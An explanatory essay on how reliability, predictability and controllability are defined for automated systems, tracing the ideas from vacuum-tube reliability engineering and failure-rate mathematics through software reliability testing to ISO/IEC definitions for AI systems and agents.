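# Predictability, Reliability and Controllability as Requirements for Automated Systems, and How Their Meanings Change

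## What the three requirements ask of a system

Engineers, buyers and regulators commonly require automated systems to be reliable, predictable and controllable. Roughly, a reliable system keeps doing its job, a predictable one behaves as people expect, and a controllable one lets somebody intervene while it runs. Engineers applied these requirements to electronic hardware, then to software, and now apply them to systems that learn from data. Legislators have written some of the same words into law. What engineers must show to use these words has changed a good deal, so "reliable" on a relay's data sheet can be a quite different kind of claim from "reliable" in a chatbot's description.

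### Faults, failures and specifications

A requirement is a stated property that a system must have before someone accepts it for use. For a passenger lift, one requirement might be that the car stops within one centimetre of floor level. The specification is the document that collects the requirements. The operating conditions are the environment and uses for which the requirements hold, such as carrying up to eight passengers indoors on a normal electricity supply.

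The usual terms for what can go wrong come from fault-tolerant computing, where a joint committee began work on a shared vocabulary in 1980. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, published by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues in 2004, sets out the mature version. It distinguishes between fault, error and failure, which people use interchangeably in ordinary speech. Suppose a relay in the lift's controller is worn. The wear is a fault, and it is dormant until it causes an error. One day the relay sticks, and the controller records the car at the third floor when it is at the second. That wrong internal state is an error. If another sensor corrects the record, the passengers notice nothing. A failure occurs only when the delivered service departs from correct service, as it does if the car stops between floors.

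A system can also fail while meeting its specification. Avižienis and colleagues count this as a failure if the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. For example, a hospital might order a lift and forget to specify that it has to fit a bed. A lift that met the specification could then be too small to move patients in their beds.

The hospital's lift passes verification but fails validation. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define both as confirmation by objective evidence. Verification confirms that a product meets its specified requirements, while validation confirms that it meets the requirements of a particular intended use. *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working page for their subcommittee on artificial intelligence, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, reproduces these definitions.

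### Reliability as one part of dependability

Avižienis and colleagues place reliability under a broader property, dependability, which they define in two ways. The original definition is the ability to deliver service that people can justifiably trust, and it stresses the need for justification. The alternative gives a criterion for judging whether a system is dependable, which is that it avoids failures that are more frequent and more severe than is acceptable.

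Dependability has five main attributes. Reliability is continuity of correct service, and availability is readiness for it. A lift that stalls for ten seconds twenty times a day is nearly always available but quite unreliable. One that runs for a year without failing and then stands idle for two months, waiting for a part, is reliable but less available. Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences, so even a lift that never moves can be safe. Integrity is the absence of improper alterations, and maintainability is the ability to undergo repair and modification.

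The list includes neither predictability nor controllability, but both come up indirectly. Justified trust depends partly on forecasts of how many faults remain and what they are likely to cause. When an authorised person intentionally halts the system, such as an operator stopping the lift, this counts as a shutdown rather than a failure.

The taxonomy also defines what a dependability requirement must include: the acceptable frequency and severity of failures, for named classes of fault, in a given environment of use. Requiring only that a system "be reliable" leaves all of this unspecified. Avižienis and colleagues saw no consensus yet on how to measure the attributes.

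### Systems that learn from examples

Suppose the lift's doors must not close on a person. Traditionally, a light beam crosses the doorway, and the doors reopen if something breaks it. An engineer can write that rule in one line and check the machine against it. Another design might use a camera and a trained model, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable values. In training, a program runs the function on thousands of labelled pictures of doorways, with and without people, and adjusts the values until the outputs mostly match the labels. Developers then try the trained model on test data kept separate from the training pictures.

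In this process, labelled pictures take the place of a written specification of what a person looks like. They cover only a small fraction of what the camera will record in use, which may include a child in a costume or a mirror that someone is carrying to the fifth floor. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (Doyle, Tucci and colleagues, 2022), a glossary developed from a survey of an international expert panel, uses the term dataset shift for a difference between the distributions of the training data and the deployment data.

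A language model is a trained model for text. Training adjusts it to predict the next fragment of text across a very large collection of documents, and further training steers it towards useful answers to requests. It usually produces an answer by drawing one fragment after another at random, according to probabilities that it computes, so the same question can yield different answers. An agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions through tools over several steps: it might search a company's files, write a program, run it and correct it. (ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) has a much wider notion of an AI agent, as an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve goals. A thermostat arguably qualifies.)

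These systems are even further from having a complete specification than the door camera is. Developers write guidance on how a language model should behave, but this guidance consists of aims and examples and does not define the right output for every input. An agent's specification for a task is mostly the user's instruction, and people leave much of what they want unsaid. Someone who asks an agent to free up disk space does not list the files it must keep. *Failure* still has a meaning here because Avižienis and colleagues define it by the system's purpose as well as by the written specification. But someone has to judge what that purpose was, often after the event, and people may disagree.

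### The ISO/IEC definitions

The 2022 standard just mentioned, number 22989, is the current international vocabulary for artificial intelligence. Its definitions of the three requirements are short, and two come from other fields.

| Term | Definition in ISO/IEC 22989:2022 | Origin of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability (3.5.9) | "property of consistent intended behaviour and results" | ISO/IEC 27000, on information security |
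| Predictability (3.5.8) | a property that "enables reliable assumptions by stakeholders about the output" | ISO/IEC TR 27550, on privacy |
| Controllability (3.5.6) | a property that "allows a human or another external agent to intervene in the system's functioning" | no earlier source listed |

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) repeats the predictability definition almost word for word, replacing "output" with "outcome". ISO/IEC's draft amendment on generative AI, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), is planned for European publication in March 2027.

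The definition of reliability does not specify a time period, operating conditions or a probability. It is general enough that Electropedia's *reliability* (2020), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary, uses the same wording for the Internet of Things. Another ISO/IEC document from 2022, TS 5723, is closer to the classical idea of reliability as the probability of working for a stated time under stated conditions. As *Update Opacity* (2026) quotes it, a reliable item does its job "without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions".

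The subcommittee responsible for the AI vocabulary has since moved in the same direction. In October 2024 it circulated ISO/IEC's *Reliability assessment of AI systems* (2024), a proposal for a technical specification, and the project has since reached the working-draft stage. The proposal cites the 2022 definition but would estimate something narrower, failure-free operation for a specified period, by statistical analysis of failure data. The proposal reports that, under another clause of 22989, a reliable AI system should give its predictions and decisions "consistently correctly", yet it excludes factual correctness from what a reliability assessment determines. This leaves open whether a chatbot's false answer counts as a failure, and the resulting estimate could depend heavily on that choice.

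Predictability, in the 2022 definition, is relative to stakeholders, so a system may be predictable to its maker but not to its users. The original privacy wording concerned what individuals, owners and operators could assume about personal data and its processing. The editors replaced the three groups with "stakeholders" and the data and processing with "outputs", but did not specify how good the assumptions have to be.

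ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200, 2024) adopts this definition of controllability and adds two conditions. The system must represent its state to a controller well enough for the controller to act, and it must accept and carry out instructions that change that state. A lift that has a stop button but doesn't show where the car is would meet only the second condition. Under this definition, the controller may be a person or another machine, but it is always external to the AI system.

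The definition in 22989 doesn't mention time, so a button that halts the car after ten minutes would arguably satisfy it. ISO/IEC 25059, a quality standard for AI systems, includes a related property called intervenability, which means that an operator can intervene "in a timely manner to prevent harm or hazard" (as quoted by arc42, a reference site on software quality). *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) adds that users should not have to monitor the system in detail or intervene repeatedly. Control theorists use "controllability" differently, to mean that inputs exist that can bring a system from any state to any other in finite time.

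Some papers include predictability in reliability. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) describes a reliable AI system as one that performs "consistently, accurately, and predictably", and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) counts predictable failure as part of reliability. Sources also disagree about how reliability relates to robustness, the ability to keep performing acceptably when inputs or conditions differ from those expected. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) found that two ISO/IEC documents treat reliability as part of robustness, while a third treats robustness as part of reliability. A broad concept can be justified, but if one score covers several properties, a buyer cannot tell from it which of them a system lacks.

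### Telling the three apart

A stopped clock is predictable but unreliable. Anyone can say what it will show at noon tomorrow, but it is wrong for almost the whole day. A runaway train on a straight track is predictable but uncontrollable, because a bystander can estimate where it will be in a minute but nobody can stop it. Doyle and colleagues make the point about reliability more generally, noting that failure can itself be predictable.

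A hardware random number generator is the opposite of the clock, because it reliably produces numbers that nobody can predict. A weaker player cannot anticipate a chess program's moves but can be nearly certain that it will win, so the quality of its results is predictable even though its behaviour is not. The time lock on a bank vault is reliable and predictable but deliberately uncontrollable, so that staff cannot open the door before the set hour even if a robber threatens them. An old car that stalls without warning but has good brakes and steering is controllable but neither reliable nor predictable. A well-kept lift has all three properties, while a drone with a damaged sensor and a dead radio link has none.

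A predictable success rate combined with unpredictable individual errors is a particular nuisance with learned models. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), a study based on interviews with practitioners, describes an "8 out of 10 correct" problem, in which most outputs are right but the user cannot tell which ones are wrong. A careful user therefore has to check all ten. A model that was right only six times in ten could well be more useful if its mistakes all fell on one recognisable kind of input. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* treats anticipating when and where a system will give a valid result as a general difficulty with AI.

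### What can change while the word stays the same

Even when a requirement keeps the same name, people can change what counts as a failure, which measure they use, where they draw the boundary of the system being judged, and what evidence they accept.

What counts as a failure depends largely on the stated operating conditions. *Comparison of ilities for protection against uncertainty in system design* (2013) divides the conditions a system may face into those in which it meets its specification, those in which it handles an anticipated exception correctly, those in which it contradicts its specification, and those the specification never mentioned. If a lift jams in a heatwave beyond its rated temperature, the manufacturer can call this misuse and not count it as a failure. The article cites the engineers Clausing and Frey, who object that "nature does not care what system engineers think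 the specified operating conditions are" and would have reliability cover every condition the system may actually experience. That seems right from the passenger's point of view, but, as the article acknowledges, nobody can list all those conditions, so the traditional numerical measures no longer apply.

What counts as acceptable behaviour can also change. ISO/IEC 25059 modifies the older software definition of functional correctness because AI systems, and machine learning in particular, "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances", as quoted in arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*. A wrong label from an image classifier may be within tolerance if such errors are rare enough, whereas a wrong sum from a pocket calculator is a defect.

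A factory may measure reliability by how little its products vary, a maintenance department by the mean time between failures, and a model developer by the share of correct answers on a test. These measures can rank the same systems differently. A stopped clock, for example, scores perfectly on variation because its reading never changes, even though that reading is almost always wrong. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a scheme for auditing AI systems, treats it as a separate question whether a measure captures the concept it claims to assess.

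The same event can count as a failure or a success depending on where one draws the system's boundary. Avižienis and colleagues observe that repair is a form of fault tolerance if the system includes the people who do the repairing. The stalled lift has failed, but a system that includes its technician has coped with a fault. In TS 8200, a controllable AI system likewise consists of two joined systems, one that implements the AI and one that implements the control. There are more boundaries to choose from with an agent, since an assessor may judge the language model alone, the model with its tools, or the whole arrangement, including the employee who approves each step.

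Evidence about a system varies in kind as well as amount. Doyle and colleagues distinguish testing, in which engineers observe a system under several conditions and watch for defects, from verification, which in their definition takes a convincing case that it will behave properly across a very wide variety of situations. The aviation software standard DO-178C requires deterministic behaviour as well as extensive testing, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. The Eticas taxonomy separates auditing whether a system performs correctly from auditing whether it fails safely, because the two need different methods. The 2024 proposal on reliability assessment relies on failure logs, which are evidence about the version that produced them. Developers may retrain or replace a model while the product keeps its name, and the earlier logs then describe a different model.

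## Reliability of hardware as a probability of failure-free operation

Reliability is classically defined as the probability of working without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. This definition is newer than the word, which Samuel Taylor Coleridge coined in 1816, according to *Highlights from the early (and pre-) history of reliability engineering* (Saleh and Marais, 2006). In *A brief history of reliability*, Høyland and Rausand (1994) place the technical use about a century later, just after the First World War, when engineers compared aeroplanes with one, two and four engines by their accidents per hour of flight.

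Walter Shewhart, Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed the theory of statistical quality control at the beginning of the 1930s, although factories made little use of it until the Second World War. In quality control, an inspector tests a product on a given day, and it passes or fails. A radio that works at the factory but breaks after forty hours would still pass. *Introduction to reliability engineering*, an industry guide, points out that this idea of quality does not include time, whereas reliability usually concerns failures over time.

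### Vacuum tubes and AGREE

Before the transistor, electronic equipment amplified and switched signals with vacuum tubes, which were fragile and aged quickly, and military equipment came to need hundreds of them. *Reliability Factors for Ground Electronic Equipment* (Henney, Lopatin and Zimmer, 1956), prepared for the US Air Force, collected the figures that alarmed the armed services. About 70 per cent of the Navy's electronic equipment was reportedly not operating properly in 1949. The Air Force could barely get 20 hours of trouble-free operation from its bombers' electronics. A study of failure reports found radio equipment in trouble 14 per cent of the time, sonar 48 per cent and radar 84 per cent.

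Tubes got most of the blame, perhaps slightly more than they deserved. Henney and colleagues report that tube replacements outnumbered all others by five to one, but this ratio compares 180,000 tubes replaced in 4,000 pieces of equipment with 37,000 other components replaced in 1,850. Per piece of equipment, the ratio is a little over two to one. Researchers at Cornell University tested tubes that the services and equipment makers had rejected, and found that roughly 30 per cent had no defect by the military specifications. Either technicians had been throwing away working tubes, or the circuits had needed better performance than the specifications guaranteed.

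In December 1950 the Defense Department's research board formed an Ad Hoc Group on Reliability of Electronic Equipment. The group recommended that the services collect better failure data, test new designs in the laboratory and the field before full production, and set quantitative requirements for reliability. The permanent Advisory Group on Reliability of Electronic Equipment (AGREE) succeeded it in August 1952, according to Bennett (1960). Saleh and Marais regard AGREE's 1957 report as a founding document of reliability engineering. *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (Cusick, 2019) quotes a passage in which they also describe the vacuum tube's unreliability as the catalyst for the discipline.

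The electronics company RCA (1969) claimed to have carried out the first reliability demonstration testing under AGREE. In a demonstration test, engineers run a sample of the equipment for a set time, and the buyer accepts the equipment only if few enough units fail. A contract could therefore require a numerical level of reliability and specify the test to check it, instead of asking only for good parts and careful work.

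### The reliability function and the failure rate

Let T be the time at which a new item first fails. Nobody knows T in advance, so engineers treat it as random. The reliability function is the probability that the item is still working at time t:

R(t) = P(T > t)

If 1,000 identical tubes start together and 900 still work after 100 hours, the estimate of R(100) is 0.9.

The failure rate is the risk of failing in the next short interval for an item that has survived so far. Suppose that 9 of those 900 tubes fail in the following hour. The failure rate at that age is about 9/900, or 0.01 per hour. In general, the fraction of the original population that fails per unit of time is −dR/dt, and dividing by the fraction still working gives

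λ(t) = −(1/R(t)) × dR/dt

Now suppose that the rate is a constant, λ. The right-hand side is the derivative of −ln R(t), so ln R(t) falls by λ in every unit of time. It starts at zero, because a new item works and R(0) = 1. Hence ln R(t) = −λt, and

R(t) = exp(−λt)

The mean time to failure is the area under R(t), which is 1/λ for a constant failure rate λ. For repairable equipment, engineers use the mean time between failures, or MTBF. People easily mistake this for a lifetime. At t = 1/λ, R = exp(−1), or about 0.37, so nearly two thirds of items fail before the mean time.

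If the 20-hour figure for electronics on wartime bombers was a mean time between failures, and the failure rate was constant, the electronics had a 61 per cent chance of lasting a ten-hour flight. *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 1* gives a later average of more than 950 hours, which would raise that chance to about 99 per cent.

A constant rate also means that an item does not age. A tube that has run for 500 hours is as likely to survive the next ten as a new one, and replacing it early achieves nothing. This makes testing much easier. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the MTBF is at least 1,000 hours, a manufacturer needs about 3,000 hours of operation without a failure, because exp(−3) is about 0.05. It can run three units for 1,000 hours each, or save time by running thirty units for 100 hours each. But if the units actually wear out at around 800 hours, the shorter test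 will miss it entirely. (Even with a constant rate, extremely high targets need impractically long tests, a problem that became acute for software.)

### The bathtub curve and the constant-rate assumption

Engineers often plot the failure rate of a hardware population against age as a curve shaped like a bathtub in cross-section. The rate starts high because units with bad joints or contaminated materials fail early. It then drops to a low, fairly flat stretch in which failures come from occasional shocks, such as voltage surges. Finally, it climbs as the surviving units wear out. Manufacturers can remove many early failures by burn-in, running the units for a while before shipping them. The formula exp(−λt) describes only the flat stretch.

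The Weibull distribution covers the other two. Its reliability function is R(t) = exp(−(t/η)^β), where η sets the time scale and β sets the shape. The failure rate falls with age if β is below 1, stays constant if β equals 1 and rises if β is above 1. Parts with the same mean life can therefore differ greatly in their chance of surviving a given time. If two parts both have a mean life of 1,000 hours, but one has a constant failure rate and the other wears out with β = 3, the chance of surviving 100 hours is about 90 per cent for the first and 99.9 per cent for the second. The chance of surviving 2,000 hours is about 14 per cent for the first and 0.3 per cent for the second.

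For several decades, the US military handbook MIL-HDBK-217 was the standard tool for predicting the failure rate of equipment before it was built. It gave a constant base rate for each type of part, which engineers multiplied by factors for temperature, quality, environment and so on. The 1965 edition gave a single rate for every monolithic integrated circuit, 0.4 failures per million hours, meaning that a million chips running for an hour should produce 0.4 failures on average. This corresponds to an MTBF of about 285 years, but that figure doesn't predict how long any one chip will last.

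*Critique of MIL-HDBK-217* (Peter, Das and Pecht, 2015) describes how the handbook's method came to be applied without enough data to support it. Military contracts often cited the handbook, so other sources of failure rates gradually disappeared. New components arrived faster than data about them. When engineers extrapolated the model for a 4K memory chip to a 64K chip, it predicted an MTBF of 13 seconds. Methods derived from the handbook also assigned constant failure rates to solder joints, which mainly wear out through repeated heating and cooling. According to the critique, by the 1990s manufacturing, design and software interfaces affected failure rates more than individual components did. The handbook was last revised in 1995, but manufacturers were still using its methods to calculate MTBF in 2013.

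Peter and colleagues call this continued use "misguided and misleading". They are not neutral, because they work at the University of Maryland centre that had recommended a change of direction, but a prediction of 13 seconds is hard to defend whatever one's view. A constant failure rate is easier to justify for equipment that contains many parts of different ages. If technicians replace each part as it fails, the equipment as a whole can fail at a roughly steady rate even though every part wears out. The assumption is much weaker for a single new part, or for a batch that entered service on the same day.

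### Parts in series and redundant parts

Reliability engineers say that parts are in series if the system needs all of them to work. If the parts fail independently, the reliability of the system is the product of their reliabilities. Høyland and Rausand trace this product law to Robert Lusser, who derived it from his analysis of Germany's V-1 flying bomb. The first ten V-1s reportedly exploded on the launching pad or fell into the English Channel, despite careful attention to the quality of their parts.

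A system of 300 parts in series, each of which fails once in 1,000 missions, has a reliability of 0.999^300, or about 0.74, so it fails in about one mission in four. For the system to reach 0.99, each part could fail at most about once in 30,000 missions. Henney and colleagues mention that by 1953 the aiming equipment for anti-aircraft guns contained 20,000 electronic parts. If the equipment had needed every part, and each had been 0.999 reliable, it would almost never have completed a mission without failing.

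The alternative to better parts is redundancy, which means providing more units than the task needs. Suppose that each engine of a twin-engined aircraft has a reliability of 0.99 for a flight. If the aircraft needs both engines, they are in series and their combined reliability is about 0.98, which is lower than that of one engine. If it can fly on either, the engines are redundant, and the system fails only when both engines fail. If the failures are independent, the probability of this is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, which is a hundredth of the probability that a single engine fails.

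That calculation is correct only if one engine's failure makes the other's no more likely. Contaminated fuel can stop both, as can a mechanic who makes the same mistake twice. Engineers call this a common cause. A simple model, known as the beta-factor model, assumes that some fraction β of each unit's failures comes from causes that disable all the units together. If a unit fails with probability q, then n redundant units fail with a probability of roughly βq + ((1 − β)q)^n. For q = 0.01, this gives:

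| Share of failures with a common cause | Two units: failures per 10,000 flights | Three units: failures per 10,000 flights |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 2 | 1 |
| 10% | 11 | 10 |
| all | 100 | 100 |

A single engine would fail on 100 of those flights. If only a tenth of the failures have a common cause, the pair fails eleven times as often as the independent calculation predicts, and a third engine hardly helps. If all of them do, the extra engines achieve nothing. (For parts in series, common causes have the opposite effect. Failures that bunch together spoil fewer missions, so the product law tends to be pessimistic.)

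*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2012) gives the Bhopal chemical plant disaster as an example of failures wrongly assumed to be independent. The vent scrubber, flare tower, water spouts, refrigeration unit and several monitoring instruments were all out of operation at once. Leveson argues that these conditions had common origins in engineering and management decisions, which made their coincidence far less surprising than multiplying their separate probabilities of failure would suggest.

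Redundant equipment can also introduce a new hazard. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, rank redundancy among the least effective and most costly ways to make a system safe. They prefer removing the hazard, for example by using a harmless material or a simpler design.

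### What the definition presupposes

A reliability figure means little unless people agree on what counts as a failure. A tube that burns out has clearly failed, but one that drifts outside its electrical limits has failed only relative to those limits. Cornell found that some rejected tubes were sound, which shows how far the maintenance record and the specification could diverge. Leveson argues that if a system has no requirements, either specified or assumed, nothing it does can be a failure.

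The definition also needs a stated period. Without one, "99 per cent reliable" is incomplete, since a device that will almost certainly last a second is very unlikely to last a thousand years. Stating a period suited military missions, which have a beginning and an end and leave little chance of repair in between.

The third requirement is a statement of conditions. A breakdown outside those conditions, like that of the lift that jams in a heatwave, need not count against the product. The stated conditions can also leave out much of a product's life, such as shipping and storage. Up to 60 per cent of the airborne equipment that the United States shipped to the Far East during the war arrived damaged, and as much as half of the equipment and spares in storage became unserviceable before use. A failure rate per operating hour excludes these losses, and Peter and colleagues note that the handbook's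 rates do not apply to storage and handling.

Predicting future failures from past ones also requires that new units and their surroundings resemble the earlier ones. Tubes from one production line often met these requirements well enough, but an AI agent with an open-ended task may meet none of them.

### Reliability and safety

Leveson argues that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, so a system can be unsafe even if its parts never fail. She defines safety as the absence of accidents, which are unplanned and unacceptable losses, whether or not anyone is injured.

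The Mars Polar Lander illustrates why reliability is not sufficient. As the spacecraft descended, its landing legs deployed and generated spurious signals, which was normal and expected. The software engineers had been told that such signals would mean the craft had landed, so the onboard software shut down the descent engines and the lander crashed. More reliable legs would not have prevented this, because the legs and the software had both met their requirements. The designers had not accounted for how the two would interact.

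Leveson supports the other half of the claim with the example of human operators. An operator who ignores the prescribed procedure is unreliable by definition, but operators have often prevented accidents by doing so when the procedure was wrong for the circumstances. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the operators followed their instructions and made matters worse.

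One could object that the lander as a whole failed, since its purpose was to land. This is right under the purpose-based definition of failure in Avižienis and colleagues' taxonomy, and the case then counts against relying on component reliability instead of system reliability. Leveson answers with the example of a chemical plant that reliably makes its product while leaking toxic material. She treats production as the plant's mission and the absence of leaks as a constraint on how it may carry out that mission. If the owners wrote the constraint into the specification, each leak would be a failure, and the gap between reliability and safety would narrow. Some gap would remain because reliability depends on how often failures occur, regardless of how much harm they do. A stronger pressure tank, for instance, may burst less often but do more damage when it does.

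Engineers who use probabilistic risk assessment can reply that they already allow for this. They trace chains of events that could lead to a loss, assign a probability to each event and calculate how likely the loss is. They can then weight each outcome by its severity. A stall that happens once in 100 trips and causes 1 unit of loss contributes 0.01 units of expected loss per trip. A crash that happens once in 100,000 trips and causes 10,000 units of loss contributes 0.1, so it deserves ten times the attention although it is a thousand times rarer. The best-known early example is WASH-1400, the Rasmussen report of the 1970s on nuclear power plants. Høyland and Rausand call it the first serious safety analysis of such a complicated system, "despite its weaknesses".

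This is a good reply to the charge that engineers confuse reliability with safety, but it is less successful against the lander, because an analyst can weight only the events on the list, and these lists consist mostly of component failures. Leveson describes an Air Force system with two relief valves, the second a backup for the first. An extensive risk assessment had correctly found that both were unlikely to fail together. An operator commanded the first valve to open, and the indicator lights came on even though the valve was still shut. The designers had wired the lights to show only that power had reached the valve, not that it had moved. The operator therefore saw no reason to use the backup, and the system exploded.

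Leveson says that nobody could have assigned a probability to that wiring mistake, and that anyone who had noticed it should have corrected it instead. She also suggests that there may be better ways than probabilities to understand and communicate risk. The valve case doesn't quite establish that, because the estimate for the two valves was sound, and an engineer deciding whether to fit a second valve would still want it. The error was to treat it as an estimate for the whole system, including the lights and the person watching them.

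## Reliability of software that does not wear out

A relay wears a little every time it switches, and two relays from the same box usually fail on different days. A program does not wear, and all its copies are identical. If one copy gives a wrong answer to some input, every copy gives the same wrong answer, and would have done so on the day the programmer finished the program. Engineers call such a mistake a systematic fault, as opposed to the random breakage of a part. Replacing the program with a fresh copy doesn't remove the fault, and a backup computer running the same program has it too.

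Guidance software reused from Ariane 4 caused the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996. Ariane 4 picked up horizontal speed more slowly. Less than 40 seconds into Ariane 5's flight, a number related to horizontal speed grew too large for the space the program allotted to it. The inquiry board found that the backup guidance unit shut down and the active one followed almost at once, because both ran the same software on the same data.

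If a program is simply right or wrong for each input, it isn't obvious what its probability of failure could mean. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) concede that software reliability is to that extent meaningless. They answer that the uncertainty comes from the program's inputs rather than the program itself.

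### The operational profile

Suppose a ticket machine's program gets the fare wrong for groups of more than ten. At a suburban station, such groups make one purchase in 100,000, so the probability of failure per sale is 0.00001. At a castle popular with school parties, such groups make one purchase in 50, so the same program fails 2,000 times as often.

The probability distribution of the demands that a system meets in use is its operational profile. Given a profile, the failure probability per input, p, is the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs that the program gets wrong. If inputs arrive independently and the profile stays the same, the chance of n inputs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. With K inputs an hour and a small p, this is very nearly

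R(t) = exp(−Kpt)

This is the hardware formula for a constant failure rate, with λ = Kp. A constant rate suits an unchanged program fairly well, but the operational profile can change, as it did when Ariane 4's software flew on Ariane 5.

Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, recommended that developers use the operational profile to divide their effort among a program's functions according to how much people use them. If a deadline cuts testing short, the most used functions will have had the most testing. This is a sensible way to reduce the number of failures, but it would give little attention to an emergency stop that operators use once in ten years. Developers have to test such functions more than their frequency of use alone would justify.

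### How long a test must run

Suppose that a program runs for t hours under its operational profile without failing. If its true failure rate were λ, the chance of this would be exp(−λt). To claim with confidence 1 − α that the rate is below λ, the tester needs that chance to be no greater than α. Setting exp(−λt) = α and taking logarithms gives

t = −ln(α)/λ

Demonstrating a failure rate of λ per hour at 95 per cent confidence takes about 3/λ hours of testing without a failure, the same multiple as in the hardware test. *System Design in the Era of IoT* (Sifakis, 2018) gives the required failure rate for an aircraft as about one in a billion hours, compared with around one in a million for a rocket and perhaps one in 10,000 for ordinary software. The rate for ordinary software takes 30,000 hours to demonstrate, or less than a fortnight on a hundred computers. The rate for an aircraft takes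 3 billion hours, or some 340,000 years.

Testing many copies at once helps more with software than with hardware, because software has no wear that a short test could miss. A few faults, such as a counter that overflows, still appear only after weeks of running. But even with 10,000 copies, the test would take 34 years. A single failure raises the total required test time to about 4.7 billion hours, and if programmers then correct the fault, they have strictly speaking made a new program, and its test has to begin again.

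The difficulty is much smaller for programs that act rarely. Butler and Finelli consider a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time before the first failure is over a million years for a program that handles ten inputs a second, but 1.3 years for one that handles a single input a day. Ashmore (2014) likewise argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in all of them. Faster computers have also made very long simulated tests feasible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the main doubt is then whether the simulation is faithful and whether the judge of each output is always right.

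### Reliability growth models

Programmers do not usually leave a program alone when it fails in testing. They correct the fault and carry on, so failures should become rarer. A reliability growth model fits a curve to the failures so far and uses it to estimate the current rate. Musa's basic model assumes, roughly, that every fault is equally likely to show itself. If λ0 is the initial failure rate and ν0 is the total number of failures the program would eventually produce, the rate after τ hours of execution is

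λ(τ) = λ0 exp(−λ0τ/ν0)

With λ0 = 10 failures an hour and ν0 = 100, the failure rate falls to 3.7 an hour after 10 hours and to 0.01 an hour after about 69 hours. A manager can use such an estimate to decide when to release the product.

Musa and Kazuhira Okumoto proposed another model, in which each repair cuts the failure rate by a fixed proportion. Early testing tends to find the faults that cause the most failures, so later repairs achieve less. With the same starting rate and a cut of about 1 per cent per repair, the two models give almost the same results for the first hour of testing, at the end of which both predict about nine failures an hour. But Musa's basic model predicts that reaching one failure in a billion hours will take 230 hours of testing, while the other predicts about 100 billion. The 230-hour figure is not credible, but an hour of failure data would not refute it. Both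 models also assume that repairs work. *Software Reliability and Safety* (Tian, 2005) describes variants that allow for failed repairs.

Butler and Finelli applied the second kind of curve to six programs from an earlier experiment. In one of them, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as testers removed six bugs, and each repair cut it to about a quarter of its previous value on average. At ten inputs a second, a rate of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights requires a failure probability of about 3 in 10^15 per input. According to the fitted curve, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that level, and finding the last would take around 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Growth models are useful for estimating whether a program fails weekly or monthly, but they do not remove the limit on how much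 reliability testing can demonstrate.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Redundancy relies on independent failures, which identical copies of a program cannot provide, but programs written by separate teams from the same specification might. In N-version programming, N such versions run together and a voter takes the majority output. Butler and Finelli show how much the reliability of this arrangement depends on the versions failing independently. Suppose each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and they run once a second. If they fail independently, the chance that two fail together within an hour is about one in 100 million. If they do not, it could be anything from zero to one in 100.

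Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions, and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen. Knight and Leveson corrected ambiguities in the specification that an earlier experiment had exposed, and they told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every version. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of another program that they trusted.

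Six of the versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If failures had been independent, the individual failure rates would have produced about 126 joint failures. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent level, but the evidence was much stronger than that level requires, since the count was 100 standard deviations above the prediction.

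Versions written at different universities failed on the same inputs, so the coincidences cannot be explained only by bad habits learnt at the same university. One Virginia version failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine version failed on all of them. Some programmers made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. When checking whether three points lay on a line, more than one programmer forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, also explained how different faults can cause failures on the same input. Some inputs are harder to handle, and different programmers get them wrong in different ways.

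Voting still reduced failures. Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives average failure rates of about 7 in 10,000 inputs for a single version and about 4 in 100,000 for a group of three. That is a seventeenfold improvement, but if the versions had failed independently, the group's rate would have been about one in a million.

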